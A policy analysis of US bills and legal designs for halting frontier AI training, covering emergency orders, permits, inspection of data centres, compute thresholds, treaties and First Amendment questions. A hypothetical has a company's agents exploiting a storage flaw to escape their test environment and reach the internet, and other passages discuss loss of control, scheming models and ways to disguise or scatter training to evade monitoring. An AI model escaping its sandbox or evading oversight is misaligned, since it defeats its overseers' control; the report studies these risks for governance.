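A separate provision of the draft covers training. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. The most obvious input is computing power, so a company might have to keep its next training run below a certain size. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research,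 which a company can do without releasing anything.

It is uncertain whether CAISI could use these limits to impose a complete pause. A developer could argue that limiting the rate of growth means allowing some growth. Officials could more easily turn a limit on inputs into a pause by setting it below the size of any planned training run. The provision appears to let CAISI apply the same limit to several companies. If so, it is the closest of the three proposals to the FDA's 2003 action against a whole type of gene therapy.

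The emergency orders would be available almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but might not have the evaluators and safety standards to help decide when to do so. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. A company that expected to pay for such damage would have a reason to stop a risky experiment before anyone ordered it to.

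### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three proposals, it most resembles drug law, because officials could stop a release by withholding approval, without having to discover the model and justify an order against it. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

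Independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers, would evaluate the models. Schiff had favoured a similar idea in September, when he called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

The approval requirement applies to release, so a company could apparently train a model and use it for its own research without a licence. But the regulator could stop a whole class of releases by refusing every application with the same flaw, and it would already know who the applicants were.

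### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they took it from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

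Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would still let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revision, but Trahan says the two are still talking.

The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

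The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help someone develop.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster could come much later. The Secretary might therefore be able to stop a model that could help someone build a weapon next year. A developer would argue that "imminent" must add something to the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk, and a court might agree.

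The threshold for reporting an incident is much lower. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the Secretary could halt the model only if officials concluded that it might cause harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

### How long an order under the July bill could last

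The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect when the developer received it and expire within 45 days.

The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of receiving the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The FDA has an easier task when it puts a drug trial on hold, because missing information can be reason enough.

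To continue the halt, the Secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional one was in force. If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, five days of the provisional order would remain. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against much the same activity unless the facts were materially different. Delay would therefore help the developer, whereas it hurts the sponsor during a clinical hold.

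A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. A halt could therefore last for years if the danger persisted. The Secretary would have to state in the order what would end it and, if the developer could remove the danger, how to do so. Anthropic had no such conditions to meet in June. The developer could also apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

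Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The halt would continue during the case unless the judge suspended it.

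Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. People who wilfully broke one could be imprisoned for up to 10 years and fined up to $1 million per violation. The prison term makes the penalty more personal than any in the state AI laws, because an executive cannot treat it as a business expense.

### What an order under the July bill could cover

The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts only certain users or purposes, or that forbids a use unless the developer puts specified safeguards in place. Such an order would resemble a partial clinical hold, and it would have allowed a more precise response than the June directive against Anthropic.

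Every order would have to name a developer and one or more of its models. The order would still apply if those models were renamed or modified, and it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on their outputs or weights, unless the Secretary decided otherwise.

However, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. A rival that had independently trained a similar model could continue, and so could someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the model's weights before the order. To halt a class of models, the Secretary would have to send a separate order to each developer, as the FDA did with drug sponsors in 2003, and find an imminent catastrophic risk in each case. The Secretary could put the same safety conditions in every order, but could not halt a competitor's model merely because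 the competitor had not shown that it was different.

The bill's definitions also leave some doubt about whether it covers a model's first training run. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and that someone has made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce. A model halfway through its first run might meet neither condition. But the bill expressly covers "development" and counts a company that has only started training a frontier model as a frontier developer. A court would probably try to give those words some effect. The bill much more clearly covers further training of a model that is already over the threshold and in use.

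Officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the Secretary would need Congress to change the law before acting against a model below the threshold.

The bill would also take powers away. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes emergency orders as "the exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would include the president, so the White House could no longer use the Defense Production Act to do so. The bill might not have prevented the June action against Anthropic, because the Commerce Secretary gave a different reason, the risk from foreign military intelligence. To challenge the action under the bill, Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part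 of the real reason.

The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Rep. Trahan's office said this clause targeted the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws.

### Kill switches

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, since an order to halt achieves little if the company cannot carry it out.

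A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or otherwise limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. At the maximum rate, disobeying an order for a year would lead to $7.3 billion in penalties, which even a leading developer would find hard to pay.

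Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that protects computer networks, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A shutdown order is mainly useful once a model is running, and it is unclear whether Homeland Security could use one to stop a training run in which nothing had yet gone wrong.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, does not mention any power for officials to trigger the mechanism. The requirement would make a halt easier to carry out, but someone would still need authority to order one.

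### Compulsory tests, a ban and a Senate compromise

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the duty would depend on a compute threshold, which the bill sets at 10²⁶ operations. Developers that broke the rules would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

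Compulsory testing does not by itself let officials reject a model that does badly. The bill would have the Energy Department use the test results to plan later regulation. According to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki, the plan would recommend standards and licensing requirements and analyse dangers such as models that copy themselves, scheme or automate AI development. Congress would then have to decide whether to create a stronger power to halt models.

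Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has a bill to ban artificial superintelligence outright. The ban would reach further than a release rule because it would make building the system unlawful, but it would be difficult to apply during training. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, so a developer could continue a run while sincerely denying that it would produce superintelligence.

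Senate leaders were working on a less drastic measure. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power officials should have and who should run the safety tests.

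### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had privately shown members of Congress a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a developer from releasing or using a model only when they foresaw an imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

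Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason not to be too strict.

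Press coverage focused on how little the draft would let the government do. Tom's Hardware complained in the headline of *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* that the bill "only kicks in" when 50 deaths or $1 billion are at stake, and that it would in effect leave Commerce as the only agency able to stop a model. The draft would also override some state AI laws. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the draft contained proposals the company had openly advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

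The complaint about the numbers is only partly fair. They describe what a model might do, so officials would not have to wait for anyone to die. California's SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act use the same figures, but Anthropic's draft is narrower than the FRONTIER Act in other ways. It leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. It covers a model's release or use but, according to Politico, not its training, so a company could keep building a model it was forbidden to release.

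Anthropic also has an interest in a strict test, which would protect it from another sudden order like the one in June. That does not make the test wrong, but it is a reason for Congress to ask whether officials could ever prove an imminent risk of that size in time to act.

### The chances of a vote

In mid-September, senators from both parties told the Associated Press that Congress would not pass an AI bill soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". According to Stanciuc, this was unusual because the industry was asking for rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just said AI developers must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed.

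By December the proposals were more detailed, and Hashim and colleagues considered them a serious response to the risks. Of the three main proposals, only the SAFE AI Act draft had sponsors from both parties, with Maloy as its one Republican. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Supporters would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

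### Which proposals reach training

The SAFE AI Act draft and the July FRONTIER Act would give officials power over development, and Sanders's ban would presumably make some training unlawful. The MONITOR Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Senate compromise would apply when a model is released. Anthropic's draft covers release and use. The AI Kill Switch Act targets models already running, though its reach would depend on later rules. The table omits Kennedy's bill because it concerns what developers must build, not what officials may order.

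| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Could it stop training? | Could it cover a class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary. CAISI could also limit development | Unacceptable or immediate danger | Yes, by limiting inputs or the growth of capabilities | Probably, if CAISI set the same limit for every company |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator in Commerce | The developer has no approval | No | Yes, by refusing similar applications |
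| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, with some doubt about a first run | Only through separate orders to each developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An emergency such as loss of control | Unclear | Depends on later rules |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody, beyond enforcing the duty to take part in tests | The developer has not submitted the model | No | The testing duty covers every model above the threshold |
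| Sanders's bill | The ban would apply without an order | The system is superintelligence | Presumably | Yes |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | The federal government, with details unsettled in September | The model is unsafe | No | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No | The test applies to one model at a time |

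## What would a law need to say for an AI pause to be enforceable?

Congress could make an AI pause enforceable with a law that bans large training runs without a permit, makes developers register each run before it starts, and lets officials suspend every run that shares a dangerous feature. None of the main bills before Congress does all three. Inspectors could check that large, known data centres had stopped training, mostly with existing methods, but they would struggle to find hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips. An American law also could not by itself stop developers in China.

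A drafter could adapt almost every element of the law from the clinical hold. The indented sentences are illustrative and do not come from any bill. "The Authority" means whichever agency Congress puts in charge.

### The ban and its boundary

> No person may begin or continue a covered training run without a permit from the Authority that is in force.

If a law required a permit for each training run, an official could stop a run by suspending its permit. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a system that would require approval for training a model, publishing its weights and offering it as a service. The paper compares this system to nuclear regulation, in which a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. An AI law could likewise require a second permit before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the finished model.

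> A covered training run is one that adds more than 10²³ operations to a general-purpose model and brings the model's total above 10²⁶, counting the training of any earlier model it builds on. The Authority may by rule change these figures or add training methods or tested capabilities to this definition.

The clause relies on compute because developers need to be able to tell whether the ban applies before they start training. Compute is an imperfect measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides developers into two groups. The smaller figure in the clause would exempt people who make minor changes to a large published model.

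The Authority must be able to lower the threshold, which the July FRONTIER Act would not allow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, a model of the same capability would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years.

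Developers can also stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Counting the training of earlier models would address much of the reuse, but not the longer computation. The paper suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might give a model trained with 10²⁴ operations an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. None of the existing thresholds it examines imposes duties on this kind of use. A second permit, for using the model, would let officials test it with a lot of computing power.

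A capability threshold would be tied more closely to the danger, but a developer could not apply it before the training run. The permit could instead require the developer to test the model at set points during the run and stop if the model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack without human help. Capability thresholds are also hard to define. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether "red lines" for automated AI research would work, and even supporters saw problems in putting them into practice.

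Officials most need to know training methods when they have to decide which runs resemble one that has gone wrong. In 2003 the FDA chose which trials to halt by vector and cell type because it could look up both in its files. An order to pause AI training might cover all runs in which agents learn by writing and executing code on shared computers. Officials could find those runs only if developers had already reported their training methods.

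### Knowing about a run before it starts

> At least 30 days before a covered run, the developer must register the planned compute, the data centres, the training methods, the starting model and the safety tests.

Officials cannot stop a training run they don't know about. New York's filing rule gives them the company's name but not notice of each run, so they would not know when or where to act.

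> The registration must name an officer in the United States who has the authority and the technical means to stop the run at any hour.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every workable arrangement depends on identifiable people with defined authority to act. If an order is addressed only to a company, its lawyers might take a weekend to review it while training continues.

### From one developer's accident to an order on others

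> The developer must report any theft of weights, loss of control or escape from a test environment within 24 hours of learning of it, whether or not it harmed anyone.

The reporting period starts when the company learns of the event. The company could not gain time, as a drug sponsor can under the 15-day rule, by debating whether the event was serious enough to report.

> The Authority may suspend every training run that shares a feature it reasonably suspects of causing an incident, and may rely on a single developer's report to do so.

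Without a clause allowing one order against a whole class, officials might have to wait for each company to have its own accident. American aviation law already allows such orders. *The Law of Stop* recounts that the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes abroad. The order took effect immediately and covered all American operators, although investigators had not yet established the cause.

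The clause might also make developers more willing to report faults. A company that stopped alone would fall behind, but competitors using the same method would have to stop too. The Authority would need to protect trade secrets while telling other developers enough about the fault to look for it.

> The Authority may suspend a run if it presents an unreasonable risk, or if the developer has not supplied enough information to assess the risk.

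The second ground prevents a developer from benefiting from ignorance about its own model. By contrast, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act only on an imminent threat of large-scale harm, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Officials who could not tell what a half-trained model could do would probably be unable to show such a threat.

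### Review, resumption and penalties

> An order takes effect when the named officer receives it and stays in force during any review, unless a court suspends it.

*The Law of Stop* contrasts two American statutes. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Labor Secretary must ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if a lawsuit is impracticable. Only the second approach is likely to be fast enough to stop a training run that lasts a few weeks.

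> The order must state what evidence or changes would end it, and the Authority must answer a complete response within 14 days.

The law would need to say when a developer may resume, so that a temporary halt doesn't become permanent by neglect. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez, surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI. Only seven contained binding duties to stop a system, and none fully explained what a developer must preserve or when it may resume. Airlines could fly a grounded 737 MAX again once they had made the changes the regulator specified, without waiting for the accident investigation to end.

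Some proposed pauses have much broader conditions for ending. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the ban they propose only after researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, and after agreement that their methods worked. No single developer could meet those conditions. A statute should therefore separate suspensions that end when the developer fixes the problem from a general ban that lasts until the science advances. Otherwise, an order issued after one accident could last for decades.

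> A developer may not use, sell or publish a model that it trained in breach of an order, and must pay a daily penalty of twice the cost of the computing. An officer who knowingly permits a breach commits a crime.

Fines alone may not deter a company that expects a model to earn billions. The risk of losing the model would be a stronger reason to comply, much as drug sponsors comply because they need approval later.

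> Inspectors may at any time enter a site that hosts a covered run, examine its records, take measurements and interview its staff.

An agency that relied on the developer's description could not tell whether a training run had stopped. *The Closing Window* suggests resident inspectors, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at nuclear power plants. Congress would have to fund enough engineers to read technical reports overnight.

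### What it means to stop a training run

> On receiving an order, the developer must suspend every job in the run, preserve its checkpoints and records, stop all other use of the model, and not give a copy to anyone else or send one abroad.

A large training run consists of many jobs, or units of work, that software assigns to thousands of chips. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model's weights, so it can stop the jobs and later resume from the last checkpoint. A pause order should give the developer a short time to save a checkpoint before stopping, much as the 737 MAX order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

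Inspectors could have the developer encrypt the checkpoints and lock them away, with access only for agreed tests. Destroying the checkpoints instead would remove evidence of what went wrong and make the developer start again if officials lifted the order. Nobody could be sure that the developer had destroyed every copy. *The Closing Window* calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and the weights are easy to duplicate. The weights of the largest published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

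A law that pauses AI training would also need to say how suspended models must be secured, because someone could steal one or start it again. Rail regulators learned in 2013 that stopped trains need similar rules. An engineer parked an oil train above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, without setting enough hand brakes. Firefighters shut down its locomotive because of a fire, the air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canada responded with rules on securing parked trains.

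The ban on internal use matters because a checkpoint is already a working model. Developers need thousands of chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. A company could obey an order to stop training and still have the unfinished model write code for its successor. The ban on transfers would prevent the company from sending a checkpoint to a foreign subsidiary and continuing to train it there.

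The order should also specify what the developer may do with the idle chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares a pause in which all computing serves customers with one in which the computing freed from research goes to safety work. Safety work might help end the pause sooner, but it can involve training models, so inspectors would have to check more closely what the chips were doing.

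### A hypothetical: one accident and four developers

The law would have to require review before training starts. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and a cluster of 20,000 would take about 145 days. If developers could start as soon as they registered, a 30-day review would end after the larger cluster had finished its run and when the smaller one was about a fifth of the way through.

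Suppose four companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, have permits and are each training a model on 100,000 chips. On Monday morning, Alder discovers that its agents have used a flaw in shared storage to leave their test environment and reach the internet. They have harmed nobody. Alder suspends the run and reports the escape on Tuesday morning. In those 24 hours, the other three companies each complete about 3.5% of their training.

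Officials search the register for runs in which agents execute code and share storage, and find that Birch, Cedar and Dogwood match. Two other companies are training models only to predict text, so their runs continue. The officials telephone the three named officers for the matching runs, none of whom can rule out the same flaw by evening. The Authority suspends all three runs that night because it lacks the information to judge the risk. Anyone who applies to start a similar run will have to wait for a permit.

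Birch sends network records showing that its agents had no route to the internet, and the Authority lifts its order after six days. Cedar finds the flaw, repairs it and lets inspectors test the repair, which takes three weeks. Dogwood argues that its storage system works differently and asks for a hearing. Its run stays suspended until the reviewer agrees, 12 days after the order. Dogwood loses that time, despite never having the flaw, because the Authority acted before anyone knew how far the problem extended.

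Waiting would also have been a problem, because a cluster of this size would complete 86% of its training run in the 25 days the FDA took to announce its wider hold in 2003.

### Checking that training has stopped

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent way to check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes excluding computers too weak to support a large run and then verifying that the rest are not training.

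Inspectors at a known data centre could compare its job log with its electricity use and network traffic. If the log showed idle chips while the meter showed full power, the company would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results matched. As a last resort, they could have the power cut off, but that would also stop the company from serving its customers.

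A pause that lets customers keep using existing models requires inspectors to distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this by measuring the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their system separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. A version of the detector hardened against evasion caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four, even though each disguise was new to it.

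These are good results for one chip, but a data centre runs many jobs at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method that uses a meter outside the chips to examine a whole site. The paper tests it on simulated power traces, for lack of real data from such a site, so the method still needs a trial in a working data centre.

A pause law could take effect before detection is perfect. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They consider chips with built-in controls much less ready, because these have no working prototypes.

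Chip inventories would help inspectors learn which sites to visit. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or their essential parts, so officials could record new chips as they left the factory. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

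A developer may also rent chips, so the law would need to cover the companies that rent them out.

> A cloud provider must identify every customer that rents more than 1,000 advanced chips, report how much computing the customer uses, and suspend the customer's jobs when the Authority orders it to.

The Authority would have to add up the reports. A developer that rented 1,000 chips from each of 20 providers would have 20,000, enough to finish the hypothetical run in 145 days, and no single provider would see anything unusual. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument that officials could detect such splitting if each provider could recognise training. The paper offers a way to recognise it from readings the chips already produce.

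### Where small and scattered runs escape

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can usually reveal a site with 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner tries to hide the site, they cannot rule out that satellites would miss one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one near 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

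At the speed in the hypothetical case, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a ban at that level can work for now even if some small sites go undetected. If the compute needed for the same capability keeps falling to a third each year, in four years the site could train an equally capable model in about five weeks. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. At the fastest rate, regulators would have very little time.

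Developers can also spread one training run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that the unmonitored hardware needed to exceed the limit would cost under $2 million for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, $31 million for the EU's threshold and $3.8 billion for California's. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but is much cheaper to evade. The paper concludes that chip registries, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make it possible to monitor such runs again.

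An order to pause training is easier to carry out if one company controls all the sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes that case from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute their own computers. Decentralised training may have no responsible officer who can stop it.

A long pause might also require limits on research, since better algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed to train a forbidden model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. Limits on research would be far more intrusive than data centre inspections, but a suspension of a few weeks would not need them.

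### Published weights

Because nobody can recall published weights, the law would have to apply before publication. It could require developers to get permission before publishing a new model, and an order could forbid publication while a run is suspended. The permit rule would also cover extensive further training of a published model, because the definition counts the compute its original developer used, but it would not cover small changes, even dangerous ones.

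Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which governments would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep using existing models. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a published Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so people could keep running it but could not train another model using that much computation.

### Foreign developers and the relocation objection

> These rules apply to any training run in the United States and to any training run abroad that an American company controls or pays for. Nobody may offer a model in the United States if its training would have broken these rules.

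Such a clause would make it hard for an American company to move its AI training to another country, which critics argue is all a national pause would achieve. The company would still be under American law, and it would need a foreign site with around 100 megawatts of power for 100,000 chips. The United States could also refuse to license exports of the chips.

The objection is stronger when it concerns foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues, who want a long halt, estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and suggests that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. By these rough estimates, Cedar's three-week suspension would use up a small part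 of the lead, but a halt of several years would use up all of it and so would need other countries to take part.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and monitors smaller ones. Members would move any group of more than 16 H100-class chips to a monitored site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets a higher limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare both proposals with *A Narrow Path*, a plan to delay superintelligence for 20 years, and *Keep the Future Human*, which would cap the compute used to create AI systems.

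| Proposal | Runs it would ban | Runs that would need a licence or monitoring | Time for the hypothetical 100,000 chips to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²² | 7 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Above 10²⁵ | No figure given | 3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10²⁷ | Above 10²⁵ | 289 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10²⁷ | Above 10²⁵ | 289 days |

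The last two proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute, which gives inspectors time to discover a violation. *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10¹⁹ operations a second, a quarter of the speed of the hypothetical cluster. At that limit, a training run would take more than three years to reach the banned total of operations.

Countries outside a treaty could still train large models. Scher and colleagues would first deny them chips and chip-making equipment, then impose sanctions, and if necessary disrupt their projects by other means. *The Closing Window* accepts that this might include military force in an extreme case. A treaty that depends on such threats could cause a conflict, especially if governments disagreed about what a hidden data centre was doing.

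China would also have to want the agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two countries could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other. The START treaties, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's nuclear sites, are a precedent.

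In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Inspecting each other's data centres would require much more detailed promises.

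## Would the courts uphold a law that lets the government pause AI?

Courts would probably uphold a federal law that expressly let an agency suspend AI training, but they might overturn a particular order. The most serious objection to the law itself is free speech, because a court that treated training as protected expression could strike down the permit requirement. Other faults are easier to fix. Congress can grant clear authority to an agency that lacks it, and an agency that gives poor reasons for an order can usually try again with better ones.

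Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. Any prediction therefore relies on lower courts' rulings and on cases about other technologies.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that two lines of Supreme Court decisions protect AI outputs under the First Amendment. Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever the source, and companies have a right to editorial control over what they publish. Barthold counts a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails as editorial decisions. A developer could add that banning training is like banning the use of a printing press, because stopping the machine also stops the newspaper.

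The government would reply that a pause law applies because of how much computing a training run uses and what the finished system might do, regardless of the opinions the developer wants it to express. An order would stop a company from running its training code on 100,000 chips, but the company's engineers could still publish the code, teach it and argue about it.

Lawyers often cite three appeals court decisions from around 2000 to show that code is speech, but those decisions settled less than that:

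- In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit treated encryption source code, the version of a program that people can read, as expressive because cryptographers used it to share ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a new ruling.
- In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit protected all source code but allowed the government to regulate what code does if the rule passes "intermediate scrutiny". Under that test, a rule must be substantially related to an important public interest.
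- In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the same test and upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs.

The most important recent ruling concerns computer files for 3D-printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The court added that an act such as robbing a bank does not become speech just because it may teach others how to do it. Under the ruling, judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did, so the court did not decide whether gun files are speech.

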